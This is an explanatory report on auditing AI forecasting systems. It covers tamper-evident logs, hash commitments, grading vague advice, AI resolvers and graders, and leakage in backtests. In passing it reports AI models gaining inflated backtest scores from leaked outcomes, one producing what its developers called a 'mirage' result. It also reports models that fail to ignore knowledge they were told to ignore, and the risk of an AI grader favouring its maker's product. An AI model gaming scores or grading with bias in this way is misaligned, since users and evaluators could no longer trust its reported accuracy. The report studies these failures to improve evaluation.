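|---|---|
| Question | Will the central bank lower its main interest rate at its March 2027 meeting? |
| Resolution rule and date | Yes if the bank's official statement announces a lower rate. No if it doesn't, or if the bank holds no meeting by 31 March 2027. |
| Probability | 80% |
| Time | Scheduled for 12:00 UTC on 1 March 2027, made at 12:07 |
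| Exact version | Model identifier and frozen version, reasoning setting, version number of the scaffold |
| Information supplied | Full prompt as sent, search queries and results, newest source dated 28 February, no market price |
| Human intervention | An operator restarted the run after a timeout. Nobody changed the question, the prompt or the answer. |
| Type | Live forecast |

Schröder and colleagues record both the model name a developer requests and the frozen version behind it, because the same name may point to different versions over time. They also keep the scheduled and actual times, the raw response, and every error and timeout. If a response is invalid, the system may try to repair it only once, and the original stays in the data.

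Saving a prompt template isn't enough, because the software fills it in and may add instructions during the run. *OracleProto* (2026) therefore recommends repeating its experiments with the stored prompts exactly as the model received them.

A forecast's issue time can differ from the date of the newest information behind it. CCMC's *Visual Schema for JSON files submitted to the Flare Scoreboard*, the format for a NASA-hosted collection of solar flare forecasts, has separate fields for when the forecaster issued the forecast, the period it covers and the latest data available. Another required field separates real forecasts from historical and simulated ones, so that readers don't later mistake a backtest for a live forecast.

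The list of information supplied to the system should include any market prices it saw. Good Judgment suspects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that some entrants copy these prices, and outsiders can't check this unless the prices are listed.

A person can influence an AI's forecast by previewing it and then adjusting the system, as well as by editing the answer directly. The rules of Metaculus's 2024 bot tournament let a person start the bot by hand each day and let developers improve their bots during the season. But they prohibited developers from previewing forecasts on open questions and then adjusting the bot, because that would bring the developer's own opinion into the forecast. A log should record such previews along with direct edits.

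If the system revises a forecast, the revision needs its own timestamped entry. Metaculus counted only the forecast standing when a question closed, while another scorer might average all the forecasts. Neither method is reliable if the system overwrites its earlier answers.

### Making changes visible

A developer can rewrite a log in its own database after the outcome is known. The simplest protection is to publish forecasts early, because the developer can't secretly change a file that other people have already downloaded. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes a cycle in which the questions come out at midnight UTC, entrants have until 23:59:59 that day to answer, and the organisers publish each forecast file a day later. However, competitors can also read published forecasts, and paying customers may not want their questions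 made public.

An append-only log lets people add entries but never change or remove them. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of US cases, deaths and hospital admissions until 2024, adopted such a rule in April 2021. To withdraw a forecast, a team had to submit a new file with an explicit blank in its place, and the earlier number could still be retrieved. Forecasts had to be dated the day they were submitted or the day before. The hub accepted corrected files only to fix bugs, and the team had to confirm that it had used no later data. New teams could add older forecasts if they had public evidence, such as the change history on the code-sharing site GitHub. That evidence needs some care because Git, the software underneath GitHub, lets users set the date on a change themselves.

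Cryptography can make a forecast log easier to check. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single character produces a different string. If every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, altering an old entry breaks the link to the next. The developer could still rebuild the entire chain, so somebody else should keep a copy of the latest hash.

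Hashes also allow a developer to prove when it made a forecast without revealing it at the time. The method works as follows.

1. Write the complete log entry in a fixed format.
2. Add a salt, which is a long random string, and keep it secret. Without one, an outsider who knew the rest of the entry could hash all 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100% and see which one matched.
3. Run the entry and the salt through a strong hash function such as SHA-256.
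4. Publish the resulting hash before the outcome is known, somewhere that an outsider controls the date.
5. Later, publish the entry and the salt.
6. Anyone can now repeat step 3 and compare the result with the published hash. If they match, the developer had written that exact entry by the date in step 4.

The hash function has to be strong. Cryptopals' *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, an exercise for programmers, shows how a forecaster can cheat with a weak one. The forecaster prepares many starting points that all lead to the same hash and publishes that hash. After the event, they write the "prediction" and add padding that connects it to one of the starting points. Requiring predictions to follow a fixed format leaves no room for this padding.

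Even a secure hash doesn't show that the AI system produced the number, since a person could have typed it in. It also doesn't show that the developer made only one forecast. With seven yes/no questions, there are 128 possible combinations of answers, so a developer could publish a hash of each and later reveal only the one with all seven right.

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) built a contest that closes part of this gap. The system hashes the round number, an account's forecasts and a 32-byte salt together, then records the hash on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. Each account can commit only once per round, so it can't submit 128 versions and later pick one. It must reveal its forecasts after the commitment deadline and before the contest's software reads the outcomes.

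Anyone can open an account, and the organisers pay the small transaction fees, so a developer with 128 accounts could cover every combination of answers in a round of seven yes-or-no questions and advertise whichever account scored perfectly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that an agent's record "cannot be falsified or selectively reported". This is true of a single account, but a developer with many can choose which one to report.

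Hashing works better when someone other than the forecasters fixes the list of questions, every registered forecaster submits one hash for the whole list, and a missing reveal counts as a failure. It also helps to limit entries. Metaculus allowed one bot per person or team in 2024, and ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts*, the instructions for a contest run by Europe's medium-range weather centre, allows three models per team. Under either limit, a developer can still test variants in private and never enter or disclose them.

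### Who should keep the log

The developer can keep the most complete record, because only it sees every version, prompt and customer question. It also has the strongest reason to leave things out, since a good record helps it sell subscriptions.

In a tournament, the organiser rather than the developer controls the questions, deadlines and scoring. The organiser can also examine the systems themselves. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, for example, requires entrants to let its staff inspect their code. But tournament organisers have interests of their own. Metaculus ran 62 of the 173 bots in its spring 2026 contest, though it reported that none of them made the top ten. It also gives entrants model credits donated by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The ten highest-placed outside developers who answered its survey all used a recent OpenAI model. OpenAI's credits had also run out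 fastest, so the choice of model may partly reflect what was free. A bot built to win a tournament may also differ from the product that the same company sells.

An independent body has less to gain from any one company's success. ForecastBench keeps separate leaderboards for models without extra tools and for systems with scaffolds, which makes it easier to see what is being compared. Entrants don't have to share their code, however, so the Forecasting Research Institute cannot rule out that someone adjusted the forecasts during the 24 hours allowed. The institute also accepts anonymous entries. One of them ranked above the superforecasters on market questions in July 2026, but nobody can use that result to choose a product because the entrant is unknown. The institute still needs entrants and attention for its benchmark, and Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, calls the institute's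 staff "colleagues".

Academic researchers can keep a record of forecasts without running a contest. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, puts forecasts and reasoning from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. It marks which questions changed status after the forecasts and notes that the forecasts have different dates, which matters because a later forecaster may have seen more news.

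The most practical arrangement for a commercial AI forecaster is to divide the work between the developer and an independent body. The developer keeps the full log and sends the independent body a hash of it every day. The independent body chooses a set of questions the system must answer, keeps the dated hashes, and can demand the entries behind any of them, including entries the developer would rather not show.

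## Turning written predictions and advice into claims that can be graded

Advice in prose usually comes without a probability, a deadline or a resolution rule, so the grader has to supply all three. Suppose a home buyer asks an AI adviser whether to buy now or later and gets this answer: "Mortgage rates will likely ease in the coming months, and prices in your area should hold steady, so it may be worth waiting." Two careful graders could disagree about whether that answer was right.

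### From a paragraph of advice to a grade

1. Collect every statement the adviser made in the period, with its date. If the keeper of the record can't see private conversations, they can put a fixed list of questions to the system every week and keep all the answers.
2. Sample the statements by a rule chosen in advance, such as every twentieth answer. Picking the interesting ones lets the grader's taste into the score.
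3. Split each statement into single claims. The buyer's answer contains a claim about mortgage rates, a claim about local prices and a recommendation to wait. The recommendation is testable too, by comparing what the same house would have cost the buyer in March and in September.
4. Give each claim a date and a test, which for the first claim could be the average 30-year mortgage rate on 2 June, as published by a named source.
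5. Turn words such as "likely" into a probability.
6. Grade the claim and publish the reason with the grade.
7. Let the author contest the grade.

Steps 4 and 5 are easier with an AI adviser than with a newspaper columnist, because the grader can copy the conversation and immediately ask the same version of the system what probability it meant and by what date. The reply is a new forecast, though, and may not match what the buyer took the original to mean, so the log should keep both the original and the reply.

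The best time for the author to object to the grader's reading of a claim is before the outcome, when neither side knows which interpretation will help. A company could have a week to dispute the date and test assigned to its system's claims. After the outcome, the grader should correct factual errors, such as a misread table, and print any other objection next to the grade without changing the grade.

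### Two fair grades for one sentence

Suppose the average mortgage rate was 6.4% on 2 March, 6.2% on 2 June and 6.6% on 2 September. The graders disagree about whether "coming months" means three months or six. If they take "likely" to mean 70% for now, they get these scores.

| Reading of "ease in the coming months" | Rate on the test date | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower after three months | 6.2% | Right | 0.09 |
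| Lower after six months | 6.6% | Wrong | 0.49 |

Each reading is reasonable. A grader who took "ease" to mean a drop of at least a quarter of a point would mark the claim wrong at three months as well.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a question on the prediction market Polymarket that divided people in the same way. It asked whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Zelenskyy went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called that a suit, while others pointed out that he had no tie and the pieces didn't match. Trading on the question had exceeded $200 million. Polymarket settles disputes through UMA, a system whose token holders vote, and they voted "no", which infuriated traders who had bet on "yes".

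### What number "likely" stands for

Several official bodies have published scales that translate words into probabilities. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 60–90% for NATO and 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The 70% used above falls within all three ranges. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that people often ignore such guidelines even when a report prints them.

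Specialists also use probability words in their own ways. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, found that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One took a "likely" avalanche to mean 8 slopes in 100. Such low figures make some sense when even a 10% chance of being buried is alarming, so it would be a mistake to grade avalanche warnings on NATO's scale.

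Instead of using a fixed scale, a grader can ask readers what probability a forecast conveys. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, had people infer probabilities from the forecasts in fourteen documents about complex political subjects, then scored those numbers in the ordinary way. A grader could show the mortgage answer to ten people who don't know what happened to rates, ask each what probability it conveys, and use the median. This measures how readers understood the advice, which is what matters to someone who might act on it.

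Many graders will instead ask an AI model to supply the number, but models don't interpret every word as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on 11 expressions and compared the answers with a summary of 20 human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. If a pundit called an event "possible" and it didn't happen, the pundit would score 0.14 using the human number and 0.26 using the models'. Even the human average is a poor guide, because some people take "possible" to mean almost zero and others nearly fifty-fifty.

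The word "likely" might also mean something different when an AI system uses it than when a person does. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled a table of the probabilities people assign to 115 expressions, averaging 336 ratings for each. They then fitted a separate table for each AI model, choosing the probability for each expression that best matched how often the model's answers were correct when it used that expression. The questions had known answers in mathematics, science and medicine, so the fitted probabilities may not apply to forecasts.

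The two kinds of table serve different purposes. If 90% of the events an adviser calls "likely" happen, a buyer who takes the word to mean 70% is getting less information than the adviser has, and the record should show this. But if the record keeper uses a set of outcomes to assign probabilities to the adviser's words and then scores the same outcomes, almost any adviser will look well calibrated. The probabilities have to come from earlier claims than the ones being scored.

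Some graders prefer to leave out hedged statements, as CXO Advisory did with its vaguest calls, but this could exclude the best forecasters' work. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate users of a public forecasting site and found that the accurate ones made more uncertain statements. A program given only the users' written explanations could tell the two groups apart about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An AI grader may pick up the same cues and reward claims that sound like a good forecaster's instead of checking what happened.

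### Two proposals for tracking public figures

In *Design Sketches* (December 2025), the research organisation Forethought proposed a browser tool that would show how reliable a public figure's past statements had been. The software would compile a database of the person's public statements, sample specific claims, date them and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the person did. The software would combine the results into a separate rating for each type of claim, and users could look at the individual grades or adjust the method.

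Forethought's best guess is to score a vague claim by taking a weighted average across its plausible interpretations. If the grader gives the three-month reading of the mortgage claim a weight of 60% and the six-month reading 40%, the score is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25, the same as for a forecaster who had said 50%. This seems fair for a claim that was right on one reading and wrong on the other.

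Forethought doesn't specify whether to average the verdicts or the scores, and the choice matters a great deal. If a grader averages the verdicts and calls the claim "60% true", the squared gap from a 70% forecast is (0.7 − 0.6)², or 0.01, which is almost perfect. Vague advisers would then get excellent scores for being half right. The grader should therefore score each reading separately and average the scores. Somebody also has to choose the weights, and putting 30% on the three-month reading instead of 60% worsens the score from 0.25 to 0.37. Like the weights on the stock market gurus' forecasts, these need to be fixed in advance.

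Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on how thorough the analysis is. Each claim takes thousands of tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for), and a meaningful record needs between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims. A thorough analysis is expensive for one reader but cheap per person if thousands use it. Where the facts are controversial, users could choose which sources to trust. People could game the ratings by saying only boring things or deleting old posts, so the tool would also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes posts.

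Forethought is more worried about social problems, including how to avoid being sued. As a defence, it suggests publishing the method in full and making clear that the tool only reports the method's results. I would not rely on this alone, since if 5% of grades are wrong, a public figure with 200 graded claims would have about ten wrong grades to complain about. A quick, public way to contest a grade would probably help more.

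A March 2026 proposal for a website collecting influential figures' predictions about AI, including those of researchers at the leading laboratories, relies more on people. The site would import forecasts from existing platforms, and anyone could submit a prediction from an interview, post or podcast for a moderator to approve. Moderators would make imprecise predictions precise where possible, and otherwise give them a rough verdict, marked as uncertain, instead of a Brier score.

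Rough verdicts are more honest than a precise score for a sentence with no agreed meaning, but they are hard to add up or compare. Public submissions are also a poor sample, because people tend to send in the predictions that made someone look brilliant or foolish. Forethought's sampling avoids this problem. The proposal also raises a danger that applies to both designs, which is that someone could build a good record and then use the trust it earned to push a bad prediction at a crucial moment.

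### How well machines write and settle questions

The AI forecasting company FutureSearch has automated most of the work for questions with definite answers. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and had them write 14,073 questions about the last months of 2025. Other agents rated each question on its quality, its clarity and whether a machine could resolve it. The researchers kept only questions with top marks on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

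In January 2026, three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled those. An expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found four errors. The system had given two wrong yes-or-no answers and had failed to annul two questions that nobody could settle properly.

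The researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound and about 95% of the resolutions were correct. With only 100 checks, the true error rate for resolutions could plausibly be between 1.6% and 9.8%. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, which suggests about 45 annulments in the full set, but the system annulled only five. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8%. A separate group of expert forecasters judged the system's questions a little more harshly, finding 12 of 149 ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

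The system had the most trouble establishing that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no news of it and got the answer wrong, because they needed to search the list itself. Checking by hand took the expert an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help, so the whole set would have taken about 325 hours at that rate.

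Other tests of AI resolvers have found more errors, mostly with older or smaller models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o was 89.3% accurate on Polymarket questions, compared with 98.2% for answers that people proposed. On sports questions, a similar system was right 99.7% of the time. Wen and colleagues tested five models on 259 questions that traders had disputed, and the models agreed with the final vote on between 71% and 90% of them. These figures measure agreement with the voters, who may have been wrong about some questions. The models were much worse at predicting from a question's wording whether traders would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

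Adding more models improves accuracy only slightly. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models the same evidence on 1,189 questions from Kalshi. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence raised this to 83.4%. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because models gave up correct answers when others argued confidently for wrong ones. But when all three independently agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. A record keeper could accept those answers and send the rest to a person.

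### How well machines grade prose

Prose is harder because the AI must also find the claims. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, by Jonny Spicer of the forecasting group Sage, compares AI models with human researchers who had graded the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's predictions. In a test on one newspaper article, the AI matched 10 of the 14 predictions the researchers had found. It gave the same score to 7 of them, so they fully agreed on half of the researchers' list.

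The number of predictions also varied between runs, from 6 to 17 with GPT-4o and from 12 to 17 with o1, a later OpenAI reasoning model. Newer models are surely better, but the test covers only one article, and its predictions were fairly explicit. Anyone extracting claims with a model should run it several times and settle the list before grading, because a list of 6 and a list of 17 can easily give different scores.

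A much larger experiment shows what can go wrong when "prediction" isn't defined. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took the 30 front-page articles from each day of December 2015 on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and asked GPT-5.1 to grade the commenters with ten years of hindsight. Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, reports that the 930 requests took about an hour and cost about $58, or 6 cents per discussion. He didn't compare the grades with human ones.

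Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* ranks commenters by average grade and prints the model's reason for each grade. Many of the grades have nothing to do with forecasting. One commenter got an A for correctly explaining that the gun in an electron-beam device stays still while the beam moves, and another got a B+ for recommending a novel about Alzheimer's disease. Someone who had only submitted an article got a C, with a note that they had made no visible prediction. The ranking also puts a commenter with 5 grades just behind one with 41, and several near the top have only 3.

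In the Hacker News discussion of the project, one reader noticed a further problem: the model had graded predictions whose stated dates hadn't arrived. Another thought it favoured comments that repeated what most people believed both then and now. Karpathy presented the project as an interesting exercise, and readers could spot these faults because he published the data behind it. A serious record would need to count only comments that make a claim that could turn out false by a date that has passed.

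### What a 5% grading error does to a score

If a grader records the wrong outcome, a forecast that missed by 0.2 appears to have missed by 0.8. In general, a gap of g becomes 1 − g, so the squared gap changes by (1 − g)² − g² = 1 − 2g. If the grader records a random share e of outcomes wrongly, the average squared gap rises by e × (1 − 2 × the average gap).

For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the average gap between forecast and outcome is twice the Brier score B. With an error rate of e, the measured score is therefore B + e(1 − 4B), or 0.05 + 0.8B when the error rate is 5%. The table applies this formula to four calibrated forecasters, each of whom always gives the same probability.

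| Forecast | Share recorded as happening | True Brier score | Measured Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.048 | 0.088 |
| 80% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.178 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Grading errors hurt the best forecasters most and make them look overconfident. A 5% error rate also shrinks the differences between forecasters by a fifth. In Bosse and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149 (lower is better). Only two of the four errors in the hand-checked sample were reversed outcomes. Reversals at a rate of 2% would shrink the gap between the two models by just 8%, so random errors of this size can't explain Gemini's lead.

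Errors that favour one side are more dangerous. When a grader reverses an outcome, the difference between two forecasters' scores on that question moves by twice the gap between their probabilities. If one said 70% and the other 30%, it moves by 0.8. Gemini's total lead over 1,499 questions was about 22.5 points, so about 28 such reversals in its favour, less than 2% of the questions, would have produced the whole lead. It is unlikely that every error went the same way and fell on a question where the models disagreed so strongly. Still, the calculation shows that a person can do more to settle the ranking of two forecasters by checking the questions on which they differ most than by checking a random sample, though only a random sample can estimate the overall error rate.

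### When an AI grades its maker's product

Gemini 3 Pro was both the main resolver and the top-ranked forecaster in that test. If it tends to misread a certain kind of rule, it may make the same mistake when forecasting and when resolving, and its wrong forecast would then be graded as correct. The hand-checked sample shows no sign of this, but it contained only two reversed outcomes.

Vague claims give a grader more room for favouritism. Forethought suggests "flip tests", in which a tester changes the organisation named in an otherwise identical case and sees whether the grade changes. For example, a tester could invent a prediction that a company's new model "will transform hospital paperwork", along with evidence that some hospitals adopted it and others gave up. The grader sees one version about Google and another about Anthropic. If Google's model repeatedly gives Google the better grade,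 it shouldn't grade claims about Google. The evidence has to be invented because real companies' products have different results.

As another safeguard, truth-bot, a small automated fact-checking project, withholds the speaker's name from its panel of models, although the claim itself may still reveal who the speaker is. If the models tie, truth-bot either passes the claim to a stronger model and discloses this, or publishes the verdict "Models split".

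Using a grader from a different company also helps, but less than one might expect. Kota found correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between the errors of models from three developers. If two models are each wrong on 18% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second will be wrong on about two-thirds of the questions the first gets wrong. The second model would therefore miss most of the first one's mistakes, so people still need to grade some claims themselves, including a random sample of those on which the models agree.

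## Backtests and live forecasts

A new system has no resolved forecasts to grade, and its developer won't want to wait months for some. The usual shortcut is a backtest, in which the system forecasts past events as though they hadn't happened yet. A developer can run a thousand of these forecasts overnight. The scores are useful only if the system has no information about the outcomes, which is hard to guarantee. Leakage occurs when information about an outcome reaches the system during a backtest.

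Even a little leakage can improve a backtest score substantially. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would give 40% to an event that did happen, for a squared gap of 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared gap drops to 0.09. Moving halfway to the truth therefore brings three-quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer, as Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They also trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of the test questions. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 per question improved it by 0.063.

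### How the answer gets in

Language models learn from text collected up to a training cutoff, so developers usually backtest them on later events. But published cutoffs are approximate, and the training data may include some newer text. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that they met on 15 November in San Francisco, although the meeting wasn't officially announced until 8 November. The model may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. The researchers suggest using only events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or only events after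 the model's release.

Leaving a gap between a model's training cutoff and the test questions helps only if the cutoff date is right. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude models on about 1,500 Polymarket questions that they labelled "post-cutoff" because the questions resolved on or after 30 June 2025. Their table gives three of the four models later cutoffs than that, one as late as January 2026, so the label is wrong for those three. The mistake may not have helped them much, since the fourth model scored best.

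Search can also leak later information into a backtest, because people edit web pages without changing the date on them. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and allowed only pages from January to September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October. A filter could catch that page, but other leaks are harder to spot. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works, probably because the search engine had learned what the date came to mean in 2021. The safest remedy is to save pages at the time and search them with simple keyword software, though the search results will be worse. Developers have to deal with leaks from both memory and search. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) found that ordinary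 prompting and unfiltered search both leaked substantially, and that fixing only one wasn't enough.

Even the existence of a question can reveal its answer. In 2021, somebody could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question is being graded in 2025, a forecaster can deduce from the date that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, could be answered in a similar way.

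Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse because they can give away their answers. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, a question nobody would have asked unless one had. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on the earlier questions in the same set, then tested it on the later ones without search. It answered up to 80% of the four-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date.

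The last route is tuning on the test questions. If a developer trains a model on "Who will win the election?" and then tests it on "Who will win the primaries?", the first answer reveals much of the second. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model is trained only on short-range forecasts. Developers can also tune by choosing between prompts. If they try fifty prompts on the same 200 questions and keep the best one, it will have scored best partly by luck.

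### Telling a model to forget

The simplest defence against leaks from training data is to tell the model to ignore them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by telling nine models to answer 477 Metaculus questions using only what was known before 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the rest resolved after every cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups. Instead, it closed 48% of the performance gap between them.

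The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Elections and wars get far more coverage, which probably makes their outcomes harder to suppress. Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap (0.086 in Brier score) than the others (0.064), even though 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. A developer therefore can't rule out leakage by reading a model's reasoning.

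The older questions were only slightly easier for human forecasters. Early forecasts by Metaculus users scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. But leakage may not explain the whole gap. Zhang and Stadie point out that a model can legitimately do better on questions that resolve soon after its cutoff, because its information is fresher. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and four of the five still did better on the earlier ones, by up to 0.061 relative to the human crowd. Staleness could explain some of the gap that remained after the instruction, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Information goes stale gradually, whereas the scores of two models that the researchers examined closely got suddenly worse at each model's own cutoff.

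### Models trained only on old text

Another option is to train a model only on text from before a fixed date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a series of such models and used one to predict the next day's stock returns from financial news. Trading on its predictions earned a similar risk-adjusted return to trading on a leading model's, so they concluded that leakage had inflated results only modestly in that task. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a later version trained on text up to 1999. The paper acknowledges that the date limit reduces performance and offers the model as a conservative benchmark for estimating how much other models gain from leakage.

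Larger models have narrowed the difference. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) describes models with up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with a version saved for each year from 2013 to 2024. The paper says the date limit reduced performance "very little", which seems generous to me. The best of these models averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense, against 69.2% for a Google model of similar size with no date limit. On one set of easy science questions, the scores were 54% and 82%. Both models are tiny compared with those behind commercial forecasters. Models like these can help measure how much a particular backtest is inflated, but they can't stand in for the product a company wants to sell.

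Datasets of old text can also contain later information. Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, could still tell users that Franklin Roosevelt was president from 1933 to 1937, according to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks that uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the model's cutoff suggests a leak. A model that knows no history would also pass, so the test is informative only if the model can recall events from before its cutoff.

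### The AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, shows how much a careful backtest can establish. Several AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts, and another agent looks into their disagreements. A final correction then moves the probability away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports these Brier scores.

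| Test | Forecasts | AIA Forecaster | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest on ForecastBench | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 (superforecasters) |
| Backtest on busy prediction markets | 1,610 | 0.1258 | 0.1106 (market price) |
| Live prediction markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.1002 | 0.1111 (market price) |

The lead over superforecasters in the first row was small enough to be due to chance, so the developers claimed only to have matched them. The final correction mattered a lot, since the best score without it was 0.1125. Applying the same kind of correction to the superforecasters' forecasts did not put them ahead. The developers also used this benchmark to compare ways of combining and correcting forecasts, so the 0.1076 may slightly overstate the system's accuracy.

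The researchers checked whether a search service leaked information from after the date it was asked about. In one case, they asked about shares in the fashion company Tapestry as of July 2024, and it returned a price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. They had an AI judge look for such leaks in 4,411 search responses and checked the judge by hand on a sample of 502. In that sample, it caught 16 of the 25 real leaks and raised 65 false alarms. After allowing for both kinds of error, they estimated that about 1.65% of the responses leaked.

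Next, they measured how much the leaks affected the score, leaving out the last two stages of the system. Removing everything the judge had flagged raised the score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166. These changes are small, but neither check covers the leaks that the judge missed, which were about a third of the total. If leaks had turned a 50% forecast into a certain and correct one on seven of the 498 questions, that would account for the whole lead over superforecasters, though it would take more to overturn the claim of parity.

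The developers also found that leakage had invalidated one of their results. When they ran their system with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model, it scored 0.1076 on the market backtest, better than the market. Their audit found leaks in 17% of its searches, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and they called the score a "mirage". Other models using the same system had not exploited the leaks nearly as well, so auditing one model provides little evidence about another.

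For the live test, the developers sampled 250 open markets each night from 15 to 21 August 2025, and 64 had closed by 26 August. The system beat the market price on these, though the developers acknowledge that 64 is too few to establish which is more accurate. No superforecasters answered the live questions, so the test couldn't confirm the claim that the system matches them. The clearest result was that search helped. Without it, the system scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50%.

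### What backtests are good for

In a May 2026 review, Metaculus said it did not trust the existing claims of parity with superforecasters, although it thought the AIA Forecaster's developers had supported theirs best. The claims relied on questions that had already resolved, several teams admitted to leaks, and nobody had reliably reproduced the results in large live tests. Some comparisons also gave the AI an advantage. The Center for AI Safety's 2024 forecaster scored 0.0999 on 177 questions, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). It beat the crowd, with 0.0934, only after its developers applied a statistical correction that they didn't apply to the crowd. Metaculus also noted that people were still ahead on the live leaderboards.

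People no longer have a clear lead on those leaderboards, so the case for parity can now be based on live forecasts. This doesn't show whether the 2025 backtests were accurate for that year's systems.

Metaculus still thinks backtests are useful for building forecasters, and so do I. A developer choosing between two search tools can't wait six months for each answer, and a moderate amount of leakage may affect both options about equally. The AIA Forecaster's backtests suggested that better search improved its forecasts, and so did the live test. But one option may benefit more from leaks, and the developer will then pick the wrong one. A team that trusted its market backtest would have chosen gpt-oss-120b. Metaculus has also found that some bot makers who never backtest do well in its live tournaments.

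Developers can sometimes correct for leakage. Zhang and Stadie argue that "backtests need not be discarded" if there is an outside reference, such as a sudden change in scores at a known cutoff, or a similar model that couldn't have seen the outcomes. They compared GPT-5.5's backtests with live forecasts from earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after it, which suggests leakage. They found no significant leakage in five other models, but their tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05, which is much larger than the entire 0.0034 lead in the AIA backtest. Stadie co-wrote both papers.

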